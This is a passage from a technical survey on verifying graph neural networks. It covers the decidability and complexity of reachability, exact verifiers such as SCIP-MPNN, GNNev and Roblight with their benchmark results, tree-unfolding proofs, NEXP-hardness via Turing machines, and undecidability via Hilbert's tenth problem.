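A certificate for reachability lists the edges of the graph and the active ReLUs, and linear programming finds the labels. If the limit n on the number of nodes is no larger than the length of the instance, the certificate has polynomial length and the problem is in NP. If the specification gives n in decimal, seven digits allow a graph with a million nodes, so the certificate may be exponentially longer than the instance. This puts the problem in NEXP.

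Reachability for a fixed feed-forward network takes polynomial time, because the number of ReLUs is constant. For GNNs, the problem can be NP-hard even when the network is fixed, because the unrolled network grows with the graph. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) prove this in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* by a reduction from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the positive integers s₁, …, sₘ add up to a target t. Their graph has a node labelled with each integer, a node labelled −t, and an edge from each of these m + 1 nodes to a node v. A fixed two-layer GNN computes the absolute value of the sum at v and assigns v to one class if the result is above 1/2 and to another if it is below.

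An attacker may delete up to m edges, so at least one remains. The sum at v can become 0 only if the remaining edges are the one from −t and those from integers that add up to t. With the integers 3, 5 and 9 and the target 8, the sum starts at 9, and deleting the edge from 9 leaves 3 + 5 − 8 = 0. Deciding whether an attack exists is therefore NP-complete, and deciding robustness is coNP-complete. Lu and colleagues also find a fixed network for the mean, but their proof for the maximum needs a network that depends on the integers.

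### Searching larger and larger graphs

If the specification sets no limit on size, one can still solve the problem for graphs with one node, then two, and so on. This search makes reachability semi-decidable, even for the graph classifiers for which Sälzer and Lange prove it undecidable.

This search could be made into a complete verifier if an algorithm could compute, from the network and the specifications, a number B such that if the instance is reachable, it has a witness with at most B nodes. The verifier would check all graphs up to that size and answer no if it found no witness. An undecidable class has no complete verifier, so no such algorithm exists for it. For any computable formula, however fast it grows, some reachable instance in the class has a smallest witness larger than the formula gives. There are infinitely many such instances, because otherwise one could list the exceptions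 and correct the formula.

Conversely, given a complete verifier, an algorithm can compute a bound by running the verifier and, if the answer is yes, searching until it finds a witness and returning the witness's size. For these specifications, reachability is therefore decidable exactly when an algorithm can compute a size beyond which searching is unnecessary.

If a search finds no witness among graphs with up to n nodes, a larger witness may still exist. In the example above, each node adds at most 1 to the output, and n unconnected nodes labelled 1 give exactly n. The smallest witness for y ≥ 1,000,000 therefore has a million nodes, although the network has only one ReLU per node and the target has only seven digits. This example has an obvious bound on witness size, but in an undecidable class there is no general way to obtain one.

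A completed search is still a proof for the sizes it covers. An engineer who has verified a network on all graphs with up to 20 nodes can rely on that guarantee if the deployed system rejects larger graphs.

### Verifying changes to a given graph

Existing exact verifiers for GNNs take a given graph and check whether a limited change to it can alter the network's classification. The specification includes a set of fragile edges, which are the pairs of nodes that an attacker may connect or disconnect. A global budget limits the total number of changes, and a local budget may limit the changes at each node. Some verifiers also let the labels vary within given ranges.

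The set of nodes is fixed, so there are finitely many graphs to consider. With 20 fragile edges, a budget of 2 allows 211 graphs and a budget of 10 allows 616,666. The undecidability results concern graphs of unlimited size, so they do not apply to these tools. Sälzer and Lange make the same point about earlier work on robustness. A proof that a network is robust around one graph covers only the permitted variants of that graph.

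Hojny and colleagues implemented their encoding as SCIP-MPNN, an extension of the open-source solver SCIP. For large graphs, SCIP-MPNN considers only edge deletions, so for a node classifier with k layers it has to encode only the nodes within k steps of the chosen node. If an attacker could also add any edge, a graph with 2,708 nodes would have more than 7 million fragile pairs.

SCIP-MPNN's main innovation is to use the budget when computing bounds. Suppose the score of the correct class at a node is the sum of three incoming values, 1, 2 and 4, while a rival class scores 5/2. If the attacker may delete only one edge, two must remain, so the correct score is at least 1 + 2 = 3 and no attack can succeed. A method that ignores the budget must allow for the loss of all three edges, so its lower bound is 0, which is too low to rule out an attack. The tool can also recompute bounds during the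 search, as it fixes more edges. Hojny and colleagues report that their bounds let SCIP solve 266 more graph classification problems. On robust instances, the bounds cut SCIP's disadvantage against the commercial solver Gurobi from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3.

GNNev, the verifier from *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, adds support for maximum and mean aggregation, added edges and changes to labels. It passes the network's layers to Gurobi in reverse order, starting with the last. The last layer involves only the chosen node and its neighbours, and the solver uses bounds in place of their exact incoming values. If the solver proves robustness at this stage, GNNev doesn't need to encode the much larger set of nodes two or three steps away.

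Roblight, by Lu and colleagues, doesn't use a general solver. It fixes the fragile edges one at a time and applies two quick tests at each stage:

- It runs the GNN on the graph closest to the original that agrees with the edges fixed so far. If the class changes, this graph is an attack.
- It computes upper and lower bounds on every score. If the lower bound for the correct class is at least the upper bound for every other class, it abandons this branch of the search. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

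If both tests are inconclusive, Roblight picks another fragile edge and tries the graph with and without it. Once it has fixed every edge, the tests are always conclusive, so the method is complete. In the example with incoming values 1, 2 and 4, with a budget of two deletions, the lower bound on the correct score is 1, which is inconclusive. If Roblight first deletes the edge with value 4, the score is 3 and the node keeps its class. Also deleting the edge with value 2 lowers the score to 1, below the rival's 5/2, so the attack succeeds.

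### Results of the exact verifiers

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* compares GNNev with SCIP-MPNN on three-layer GNNs with sum aggregation. The tests use two citation networks, Cora with 2,708 nodes and CiteSeer with 3,312, and two collections of small biochemical graphs. MUTAG contains 188 graphs with about 18 nodes each, and ENZYMES contains 600 with about 33 each. The tools had 300 seconds for each node or graph, and the attacker could only delete edges.

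| Dataset | Problems | Budget | Solved by GNNev | Solved by SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 10 | 2,708 | 2,706 |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 50 | 3,295 | 3,305 |
| MUTAG | 188 | 10 | 136 | 70 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 5 | 152 | 35 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 50 | 544 | 20 |

On the citation networks, the two tools solve almost the same number of problems, though GNNev is usually faster on Cora. Graph classification is harder because every node affects the output. A larger budget doesn't always make a problem harder. On ENZYMES, GNNev solves more problems with a budget of 50 than with 5, and only 2 of the 544 graphs it solves are robust. Attacks are presumably easy to find when so many deletions are allowed.

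Lu and colleagues compare all three tools on four-layer GNNs. The next table gives the number of problems solved, with the average time per solved problem in brackets. The time limit was 300 seconds per node problem and 600 seconds per graph problem. Each node or graph appears several times with different budgets, up to 10 for nodes and 5 for graphs. In the graph problems, the attacker could also add edges.

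| Dataset | Problems | Roblight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10,832 | 10,812 (0.36 s) | 7,509 (27.13 s) | 8,912 (53.63 s) |
| CiteSeer | 13,248 | 13,222 (0.13 s) | 12,193 (14.70 s) | 12,935 (13.06 s) |
| MUTAG | 1,128 | 1,128 (0.14 s) | not tested | 478 (128.72 s) |
| ENZYMES | 3,600 | 3,385 (15.94 s) | not tested | 672 (113.98 s) |

Here SCIP-MPNN solves more problems than GNNev on both citation networks, so neither is better in general. The three-layer comparison ran SCIP-MPNN with Gurobi as its solver, whereas Lu and colleagues used SCIP because a bug in the Gurobi version can make it report a feasible problem as infeasible. SCIP-MPNN would then certify a vulnerable node as robust, so it may have given wrong answers to some of the problems it solved in the first table. All these figures come from developers of the competing tools, and Chia-Hsuan Lu is an author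 of both the GNNev and the Roblight papers.

Both tables use a weak form of robustness, the only one SCIP-MPNN supports, which requires that just one rival class not score higher than the correct one. Cora has seven classes, so five rivals go unchecked. Roblight certifies 9,132 of the Cora problems as robust in this weak sense, but only 6,824 when it checks every rival.

Roblight can also find the largest budget at which a node keeps its class, which Lu and colleagues believe no earlier tool could compute exactly. On Cora with sum aggregation, for 580 of the 2,708 nodes, deleting a single edge can change the node's class. The tool reports 1,447 nodes as robust and runs out of time on 17.

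Tests with GNNev found similar weaknesses in networks for fraud detection. On a graph of Amazon users, changing only the length of a username, within the range 1 to 10, was enough to change the class that a GNN with mean aggregation assigned to 29.1% of the tested nodes. The tests covered a selection of correctly classified nodes with at most 200 nodes within three steps, so the figure may not hold for users with more connections.

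Roblight cannot handle changes to labels. According to the GNNev paper, it also cannot produce certificates for checking its results independently, unlike methods based on mixed-integer programming. Depth still limits all these tools. In GNNev's tests on Cora with sum aggregation, the average gap between upper and lower bounds was 0.58 after the first layer, 7.46 after the second and 91.94 after the third. Lu and colleagues knew of no exact results for GNNs with more than four layers and 32 values per node in each layer.

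### Enclosing the set of outputs

A verifier can avoid the exponential search by giving up completeness. Ladner and colleagues compute a set that contains every possible output when some labels and edges are uncertain. If the whole set satisfies the output specification, the network is robust. If part of it does not, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce any output in that part.

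The simplest such sets are intervals, but they do not record how values depend on each other. If a lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic only shows that a − a lies between −2 and 2. Ladner and colleagues instead use polynomial zonotopes, which describe each value as a polynomial in shared parameters between −1 and 1. The two copies of a then refer to the same parameter and cancel. These sets also allow exact multiplication, which is necessary when both the edges and the values passing along them are uncertain. The method replaces each activation function with a polynomial and adds an error term large enough to cover the difference.

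The running time is polynomial in the number of uncertain edges and label entries. The method also works with any activation function that acts on each number separately, including the sigmoid, for which nobody knows whether a complete verifier is possible. Ladner and colleagues demonstrate the method on three benchmark datasets with graph convolutional networks, which scale each neighbour's contribution according to the degrees of both nodes, so deleting one edge also changes the weights of remaining edges.

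## Graphs of any size with a limit on the number of neighbours

For a node classifier, a limit on the number of neighbours can replace a limit on the number of nodes. If the classifier has k layers and each layer sums over neighbours, its output at a chosen node depends only on nodes within k steps. If no node has more than d neighbours, the number of nodes within k steps is bounded, however large the graph is. Sälzer and Lange use this to build a complete verifier. Their input specifications limit the number of neighbours to d and can also require every label within a given distance of the chosen node to satisfy certain linear inequalities. The labels can be any real numbers.

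For example, suppose a single-layer network computes ReLU(sum − own), all labels lie between 0 and 1, and we ask whether the output can be at least 5/2. A node with j neighbours outputs at most j, and it reaches j when its own label is 0 and all its neighbours have the label 1. If d = 2, then j can only be 0, 1 or 2, so the answer is no for graphs of every size. If d = 3, the answer is yes, and a witness is a node labelled 0 with three neighbours labelled 1.

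### Unfolding a graph into a tree

With more layers, the output also depends on the neighbours' own neighbours, and some of these may be the same node or be joined by an edge. The proof avoids this by replacing the graph with a tree on which the network gives the same output.

The tree's nodes are the walks that start at the chosen node, have at most k steps and never go straight back along the edge they have just used. Each walk gets the label of the graph node where it ends, and an edge joins two walks if one extends the other by a single step. The tree therefore contains a copy of a graph node for each walk that ends there. Walks can't turn straight back because a copy's parent already represents the graph node that the walk came from, so another copy of that node among the children would add its vector to the sum twice.

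For example, let a, b and c form a triangle with labels 1, 2 and 4. The chosen node is c, and the network has two layers that each compute ReLU(sum − own). The five walks are c (no steps), c–a, c–b, c–a–b and c–b–a, so the tree is a path of five nodes with c in the middle.

| Node in the tree | Distance from the root | Label | After layer 1, in the tree | After layer 1, in the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
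| c | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| second copy of b | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| second copy of a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The two outermost copies have the wrong values after layer 1, because each lacks a neighbour that its original has. These values don't affect the result at c, because the second layer at c uses only the values of c, a and b. It returns 5 + 3 − 0 = 8 on both graphs.

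The general proof uses induction on the layers to show that after i layers, every copy at depth k − i or less has the same vector as its original. This holds for i = 0 because each copy has its original's label. Suppose it holds for i, and take a copy at depth k − i − 1 or less. Its neighbours in the tree correspond one to one with its original's neighbours, and they have the same vectors because they are at depth k − i or less. The combining network therefore receives the same own vector and the same sum for the copy and its original, so it produces the same result for both. After all k layers, the root has the same vector as the chosen node, so the network's output is the same at both.

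The tree also satisfies the input specification. No copy has more neighbours than its original, so the tree's degree is at most d. A copy at depth i comes from a node at most i steps from the chosen node, so its label satisfies any inequalities that apply within that distance. If the specification restricts labels further out than the network's layers reach, k should be that larger distance. Conversely, any tree that satisfies the specification is a permitted graph. The answer to the reachability question is therefore yes exactly when some tree of depth at most k and degree at most d is a witness.

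Benedikt and colleagues use a similar construction for directed graphs, called unravelling, a term from modal logic. The construction only works for conditions that still hold after the graph is unfolded into a tree. The argument doesn't apply to a specification that requires the graph to contain a triangle, for example, because no tree contains one.

### Counting the trees

The root of such a tree has at most d children. Every other node has a parent and so at most d − 1 children. The largest tree therefore has

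1 + d + d(d − 1) + d(d − 1)² + … + d(d − 1)ᵏ⁻¹

nodes. The next table gives this number for d = 3, along with the number of different tree shapes of depth at most k. Trees that differ only in the order of the children count as one shape, because the sum ignores that order.

| Layers k | Nodes in the largest tree | Tree shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 22 | 286 |
| 4 | 46 | 52,394 |
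| 5 | 94 | 1,975,391,620 |
| 10 | 3,070 | more than 10^293 |

With each additional layer, the largest tree roughly doubles in size and the number of shapes is roughly squared. Both numbers are finite for any d and k, which is enough for decidability.

### Checking each tree

For each tree shape, the verifier unrolls the GNN into a feed-forward network, as for any other fixed graph, and adds the specification's inequalities for each node's label. This gives a reachability problem with a fixed number of real inputs, which a complete verifier for ReLU networks can solve. The GNN verifier reports yes as soon as it finds a shape whose problem has a solution, and no if there is no such shape. A no answer holds for graphs of every size.

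The unrolled network can skip some layers at every node except the root. The last layer matters only at the root, the layer before it only at the root and its neighbours, and so on, so a node at depth j needs only the first k − j layers. For the largest tree with d = 3 and k = 3, the unrolled network needs 15 copies of a combining network instead of 66 (3 layers at each of 22 nodes). With k = 10, it needs 3,049 copies. If each copy has 32 ReLUs, that makes 97,568 ReLUs, plus those in the output network.

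The published proof contains a small mistake at this point. To pass a label x into the unrolled network, it uses the formula ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), which is described as the identity. The formula returns only the positive part of x. For x = −2, it gives ReLU(0 − 2) = 0. This can change the answer to the reachability question. If a one-layer GNN computes ReLU(−x) from each node's own label x, a node with the label −1 outputs 1, but the paper's unrolled network would output 0 for every label, so 1 would be wrongly classified as unreachable.

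Storing each label x as the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) fixes the problem and leaves the theorem unchanged. For x = −2 the pair is (0, 2), and the next layer can recover the label as 0 − 2. Neither number is negative, so further ReLUs leave both unchanged. The sum of several labels is the sum of their first numbers minus the sum of their second numbers.

Practical tools also use the fact that a node's output depends only on its surroundings. GNNV, the tool in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, can check a single node of a given graph from the subgraph around it when node or edge labels are uncertain. It approximates the ReLUs, so it isn't complete, and it doesn't yet handle added or deleted edges. Its guarantees therefore apply to one known graph, whereas the tree argument covers every graph of degree at most d.

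### An upper bound on the cost

Listing 10^293 tree shapes is hopeless, but a certificate only has to describe one of them. As for graphs with a limited number of nodes, it lists the edges and the active ReLUs, and linear programming finds the labels. The number of layers can't exceed the length of the instance, so the tree has at most exponentially many nodes, and the certificate and the linear program are at most exponentially long. This puts the problem in NEXP. (If the specification restricts labels within some distance and states this distance in decimal, the tree can be much larger, so the bound assumes that the distance is at most polynomial in the length of the instance.)

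The labels of a witness may also need to be very long. Sälzer and Lange's bound on the length of rational witnesses is polynomial in the size of the feed-forward network, but the unrolled network may be exponentially larger than the GNN. Their result therefore guarantees labels with at most exponentially many digits. It also shows that allowing irrational labels never changes the answer.

The exponential growth comes from the number of layers. For GNNs with at most four layers, for example, the largest tree has at most about d⁴ nodes. If the instance is at least d symbols long, the certificate has polynomial length and the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because on a single isolated node the neighbour sum is 0 and the GNN is an ordinary feed-forward network. Most GNNs in practice have only a few layers, so the case with a fixed limit on layers is more relevant to them, although d⁴ is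 10⁸ when d is 100.

### A matching lower bound

For GNNs with many layers, the exponential running time appears to be unavoidable. In *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*, Sälzer (2026) studies the problem of deciding, given a GNN with neighbour sums and truncated ReLU and a number d, whether the GNN accepts some node of some graph with rational labels and degree at most d. The GNN accepts a node if its final output there is exactly 1. Sälzer proves that the problem is NEXP-hard, even when d is fixed at 3. Together with the upper bound, which Sälzer credits to an earlier doctoral thesis, this makes the problem NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

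The preprint dates from November 2026 and has not yet been peer-reviewed, but its proof is short enough to check by hand.

A proof of NEXP-hardness has to cover every problem in NEXP, so it starts from the machines that define the class, which are nondeterministic Turing machines. A Turing machine has a finite set of states and a head that moves along an endless tape of symbols. In each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head, writes a symbol in its place, moves the head one position left or right, and enters a new state. A nondeterministic machine may have several instructions to choose from in a step, and it accepts an input if some sequence of choices leads to an accepting state. Every problem in NEXP has such a machine that always stops within 2^h steps, where h is polynomial in the length of the input w. The reduction turns w into a GNN that accepts a node of some graph of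 degree at most 3 if and only if the machine accepts w. The graph's labels describe a run of the machine, and the GNN checks them.

### A tape as one rational number

A configuration is a complete description of the machine at one moment. Three numbers between 0 and 1 are enough to store it. One identifies the state, one stores the tape to the left of the head, and one stores the rest of the tape, starting with the symbol under the head.

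Each half of the tape works as a stack, because the machine can only change it at the end nearest the head. Suppose the tape symbols are 1 and 2, with 1 as the blank. If a half contains the symbols s₁, s₂, s₃, …, starting nearest the head, we can read them as digits in base 4 and store the number s₁/4 + s₂/16 + s₃/64 + …. A half that contains only blanks is stored as 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

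Adding a symbol s to a half with value x gives (x + s)/4, and removing it again gives 4x − s. For example, pushing a 2 onto the blank half gives

(1/3 + 2)/4 = 7/12

and popping the 2 gives 4 · 7/12 − 2 = 1/3, the original value. If we tried to pop a 1 instead, we would get 4 · 7/12 − 1 = 4/3, which is greater than 1 and so not a permitted value. This always happens with the wrong symbol. Every half of the tape has a value between 1/3 and 2/3, so removing a 1 where there is a 2 gives at least 4/3, and removing a 2 where there is a 1 gives at most −1/3. The requirement that the result lie between 0 and 1 therefore determines which symbol is under the head.

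Every instruction of the machine now becomes a list of linear conditions on six numbers, three for the old configuration and three for the new one. Take the instruction "in state p, if the symbol is 2, leave it there, move right and enter state q". Let L and R be the old values of the left and right halves, and L′ and R′ the new ones. The conditions are

R′ = 4R − 2, L′ = (L + 2)/4, 0 ≤ R′ ≤ 1

together with two equations that fix the old state as p and the new one as q. From L = 1/3 and R = 7/12 we get L′ = 7/12 and R′ = 1/3, so the 2 is now to the left of the head.

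A pair of configurations is a valid step if it satisfies at least one of these lists. Another list lets an accepting configuration repeat, so that a run that accepts early can still have exactly 2^h steps.

### Splitting the run in half

The run may have exponentially many steps, but the GNN must have polynomial size and so only polynomially many layers. The reduction therefore uses a binary tree of depth h, because the network could never check the far end of a path with one configuration per node. Each tree node stores the start and end configurations of some part of the run. The root covers the whole run, its left and right children cover the first and second halves, and the halving continues down to the leaves, which each cover a single step.

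For a run of four steps through the configurations c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄, the tree has seven nodes.

| Level | Stored pairs, from left to right |
|---|---|
| 0 | (c₀, c₄) |
| 1 | (c₀, c₂), (c₂, c₄) |
| 2 | (c₀, c₁), (c₁, c₂), (c₂, c₃), (c₃, c₄) |

With h = 20, the tree covers more than a million steps, though every leaf is within 20 edges of the root. An inner node has two children and a parent, so degree 3 is enough.

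Each node can check its part of the tree by comparing its label with its neighbours' labels:

- At an inner node, the left child's pair must begin with the node's own start, the right child's pair must end with the node's own end, and the left child's end must equal the right child's start.
- At a leaf, the two configurations must form a valid step.
- At the root, the start must be the machine's initial configuration on w, and the end must be accepting.

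If all these checks succeed, the root's pair is the start and end of a valid run of 2^h steps. This follows by induction from the leaves, where each pair is one valid step. If a node's two children cover valid runs of equal length, and the first run ends where the second starts, then the node covers a valid run of twice that length.

A node receives only the sum of its neighbours' vectors, which would normally mix up the vectors of its two children and its parent. The reduction therefore gives every node a type, made up of its level and whether it is a left or right child. A label has a separate block of seven numbers for each type, three for each of the two configurations and one that marks the type. A node fills in only the block for its own type, with the marker set to 1, and leaves all other blocks at 0. With h = 3 there are eight types, so each label contains 56 numbers.

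When a node at level 0 adds up its neighbours' labels, the block for left children at level 1 contains only the left child's pair, since the other neighbours contribute zeros to it. The marker in that block counts the neighbours of this type. If the marker is not 1, the node has no left child or more than one, and the check fails.

### Passing errors to the root

The first layer carries out these checks and records the result as an error flag, a number between 0 and 1 that is 0 exactly when all of a node's conditions hold. For a condition a ≤ b, the flag is the truncated ReLU of a − b. If several conditions must all hold, the network adds their flags and truncates the sum at 1. If at least one of several lists of conditions must hold, as for the steps of the machine, it takes the smallest flag. Truncated ReLUs can compute the smaller of two flags x and y, since min(x, y) is the truncated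 ReLU of x − t, where t is the truncated ReLU of x − y.

The conditions for the root have a second flag. Every node computes this flag too, but only its value at the chosen node counts.

In each of the next h layers, every node adds its neighbours' first flags to its own and truncates the sum at 1. Flags are never negative, so they can't cancel. If a leaf has an error of 1/100, the flag at its parent is at least 1/100 one layer later, and after h layers the error has reached the root. The last layer returns the truncated ReLU of 1 minus both flags, which is at most 99/100 in this example. The output is exactly 1 only if neither the root nor any node within h steps of it has an error.

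If the machine accepts w, labelling a binary tree with an accepting run gives a graph that the network accepts. Conversely, any accepted graph contains an accepting run, which can be found by following the left and right children from the chosen node. The graph doesn't have to be a tree, because even if two branches share a node, each part of the run is still valid and the parts still fit together. This direction doesn't use the limit of three neighbours either, so the same GNN proves NEXP-hardness for graphs of unlimited degree.

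The network has h + 2 layers, and each label contains 14(h + 1) numbers, so an algorithm can construct the network in polynomial time. Ordinary ReLU gives the same result, because the truncated ReLU of x equals ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)).

### Why label precision raises the cost

The tree's exponential number of nodes does not by itself explain the problem's complexity. If all labels come from a fixed finite set, such as vectors of zeros and ones, the trees can be just as large, but Sälzer points out that the same degree-bounded problem is then in PSPACE. Most researchers expect NEXP to be larger than PSPACE, although nobody has proved it.

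A PSPACE algorithm can check the tree while storing only one branch at a time. It guesses a node's label and its vectors after each layer, then visits the node's children one by one, adding their vectors to a running total. After the last child, it adds the parent's vectors, checks that the total leads to the guessed values, and erases everything below the node. For k = 10, a branch has 11 nodes, while the whole tree has 3,070. The stored numbers have polynomially many bits because the labels are short and each layer makes the numbers only moderately longer.

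With unlimited rational labels, a single number may be too long to store. A machine that runs for 2^20 steps can write about a million symbols on its tape. In base 4 each symbol takes two bits, so one label may need about two million bits, and this length doubles whenever h increases by 1. The reduction needs labels this long, because labels with polynomially many bits could describe only tapes of polynomial length, and a machine with such a tape can solve only problems in PSPACE.

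The lower bound therefore has little bearing on networks that run on ordinary hardware. A 32-bit number holds only 16 base-4 digits, and rounding would hide the small errors that the flags have to detect. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, show that a general verification problem for GNNs with fixed-width arithmetic is in PSPACE for any reasonable activation function. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, so rounding does not make verification easy in the worst case. Benedikt and colleagues prove that satisfiability for GNNs with truncated ReLU and neighbour sums on coloured graphs is in PSPACE even without a limit on the degree.

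### A node adjacent to all others

The tree argument fails if the input specification can require a hub, meaning a node adjacent to every other node. A hub in a graph with n nodes has n − 1 neighbours, so no fixed degree limit allows hubs in graphs of every size. A specification that required both a hub and a degree of at most d would be easy to verify, but only because it would limit graphs to at most d + 1 nodes.

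Unfolding doesn't preserve this condition. Every node in the triangle above is adjacent to the other two, but its unfolded tree is a path of five nodes, where no node is adjacent to all the others. The tree gives the same output as the triangle but violates the specification, so searching through trees is no longer enough to decide reachability.

No other method can replace the search. Sälzer and Lange observe that reachability for node classifiers becomes undecidable as soon as input specifications can require a hub, meaning a node adjacent to every other node. Adding the hub's own vector to the sum over its neighbours gives the sum over the whole graph, so a node classifier can compute what would otherwise need a graph classifier. It can have every node check its surroundings for errors and collect all the error flags at the hub, however large the graph is. The undecidability proof for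 graph classifiers needs only this, so it also works here.

That proof needs only graphs in which each node has at most four neighbours. Adding a hub gives each of these nodes one more neighbour, so a single node of unlimited degree is enough to make the problem undecidable, even if all other nodes have at most five neighbours. In a payment network, for example, almost every customer may deal with only a few others, while the payment company's account is linked to all of them. A verifier that relies on a degree limit could not cover such networks at every size. If the specification requires an account of this kind and the labels can be arbitrary numbers, no complete verifier exists.

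## Global sums and unbounded activations

The undecidability proof for graphs with a hub relies on labels that can be arbitrary numbers. When labels come from a finite set, as in coloured graphs, satisfiability is decidable for networks with truncated ReLU and neighbour sums, without any limit on the degree, because Benedikt and colleagues prove that this problem is in PSPACE. The problem can become undecidable again, even on coloured graphs, if a layer can also add up the vectors of all nodes in the graph, or if ordinary ReLU replaces truncated ReLU. Either change can allow a network to check whether one number is the product of two others, although each layer only computes weighted sums.

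Benedikt and colleagues work with directed graphs and allow three kinds of sum in a layer:

xᵢ(v) = σ(C·own + A·out + B·in + G·all + b)

Here own is v's current vector, out is the sum over the nodes that v points to, in is the sum over the nodes that point to v, and all is the sum over every node in the graph. The sums out and in are local aggregation, and all is global readout. A network is local if G = 0 in every layer, and outgoing-only if B = 0 in every layer. A layer mixes if it uses both local aggregation and global readout. The results below for networks that read edges in both directions also hold for undirected graphs.

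### Hilbert's tenth problem

In 1900, David Hilbert asked for an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no such algorithm exists. The problem is also undecidable over the natural numbers, even for systems in which every equation has the form u = 1, x = y + z or x = y·z, because any polynomial equation can be rewritten as such a system. For example, x·y = z + 1 becomes u = 1, p = x·y and p = z + u.

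Without the products, the problem would be decidable, because there is an algorithm that decides every statement of Presburger arithmetic, which covers whole numbers with only addition and comparison. A complete verifier may therefore be possible for networks that can compare only sums of counts, but probably not for networks that can also enforce x = y·z.

### Multiplying with a local and a global count

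Benedikt and colleagues reduce Hilbert's tenth problem to satisfiability for networks with truncated ReLU and mixing. They represent each variable by a colour, and its value is the number of nodes with that colour. Two conditions then enforce x = y·z:

- Every y-node points to exactly as many x-nodes as there are z-nodes in the whole graph.
- Exactly one y-node points to each x-node.

For 2·3 = 6, the graph looks like this, with all edges pointing downwards:

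```
      y1              y2            z1    z2    z3
    / | \           / | \
  x1  x2  x3      x4  x5  x6
```

The conditions ensure that x = y·z because both sides equal the number of edges from y-nodes to x-nodes. Each y-node has z such edges, so there are y·z of them. Each x-node receives exactly one, so there are also x. With only five x-nodes, the two y-nodes above would still need six edges in total, so some x-node would have to receive at least two.

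A three-layer network can check both conditions. Let X and Y be 1 at nodes of the colour in question and 0 elsewhere, write out(x) for the number of x-nodes that a node points to, and so on. The first layer computes the truncated ReLU of each of these four numbers at every node:

out(x) − all(z), all(z) − out(x), in(y) − 1, 1 − in(y)

The counts are whole numbers, so each result is 0 or 1. The first two results are both 0 exactly when out(x) = all(z), and the last two are both 0 exactly when in(y) = 1. The second layer discards violations at nodes where the condition doesn't apply. If e is the sum of the first two results, the truncated ReLU of e + Y − 1 is 1 only at a y-node that breaks the first condition. The layer does the same for the second condition, using the last two results and X. The third layer adds these values over all nodes and returns the truncated ReLU of 1 minus the total,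 which is 1 if there are no violations and 0 otherwise.

The comparison of out(x) with all(z) is the only check that uses a local and a global count in the same inequality.

The other equations need only simple counting. The network checks x = y + z by comparing the three global counts, and u = 1 by counting the u-nodes. In the published proof, each equation has its own copy of all the coloured sets, so the edges for one product can't interfere with those for another. The network also checks that the copies have equal sizes and that no node belongs to two sets. If the system has a solution, the matching graph passes every check. Conversely, the sizes of the sets in any accepted graph solve the system. An algorithm for satisfiability would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem. The last layer gives the same result at every node, so the reduction also shows that universal satisfiability is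 undecidable.

The reduction also shows that searching small graphs can be misleading. The equation x² = 61y² + 1 has infinitely many solutions with y ≥ 1, but the smallest has x = 1,766,319,049. A network that encodes this equation needs a modest number of colours, yet every graph it accepts has more than 3 × 10^18 nodes, because each contains a set of x² nodes.

### Keeping the two kinds of sum in separate layers

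Many GNNs use neighbour sums in most layers and a global sum only at the end. In *Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification*, Benedikt, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that satisfiability is decidable for truncated ReLU networks on coloured graphs if no layer combines neighbour sums with a global sum. The purely local and purely global layers may come in any order.

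A non-mixing network can pass global information to a later local layer, but only after truncating it. Suppose one layer stores the truncated ReLU of all(z)/100. This value is different for each number of z-nodes from 0 to 100, but it is 1 for every larger number. Smaller weights raise this limit but can't remove it, because every layer of a truncated ReLU network has only finitely many possible outputs on coloured graphs. A y-node therefore can't check whether it has as many x-neighbours as the graph has z-nodes when these numbers can be arbitrarily large.

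The decidability proof first translates the network into a logical formula with Presburger quantifiers, which express linear inequalities between the numbers of nodes with given properties. For example, a local quantifier can express that a node has at least twice as many green neighbours as red ones, and a global quantifier can express the same comparison over all nodes in the graph. If the network is non-mixing, no inequality contains both local and global counts.

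The next step is to add colours and rewrite every such formula in a normal form with two parts: a local part, which uses only neighbour counts, and separate linear conditions on the total number of nodes of each colour. The remaining problem is to decide whether some graph satisfies both parts.

Earlier work on related logics described all possible totals by linear inequalities as well, and then solved everything as one system. But it also showed that the totals allowed by a local formula don't always have such a description. For example, suppose that each A-node points to as many C-nodes as A-nodes, and that exactly one A-node points to each C-node. The number of C-nodes then equals the number of edges between A-nodes. If the number of A-nodes is a and no node points to itself, the number of C-nodes can be anything from 0 to a(a − 1). The upper limit is a curve, which no finite combination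 of linear inequalities can describe.

This curve is only an upper limit, so it doesn't let the network multiply. To force the number of C-nodes to equal a(a − 1), the formula would have to require every A-node to point to all other A-nodes, which again means comparing a neighbour count with a global count.

The 2026 proof by Benedikt and colleagues avoids the curve by first looking for a decomposed structure, a graph with looser rules. Several edges may join two nodes, a node may point to itself, and extra "phantom" nodes may hold part of another node's neighbourhood. Under these rules, linear equations are enough. The possible neighbourhoods of a node are combinations of finitely many building blocks, such as "one A-node and one C-node" in the example. The unknowns count how often each block occurs in the whole structure. The equations require the number of edges leaving one colour for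 another to match the number arriving there.

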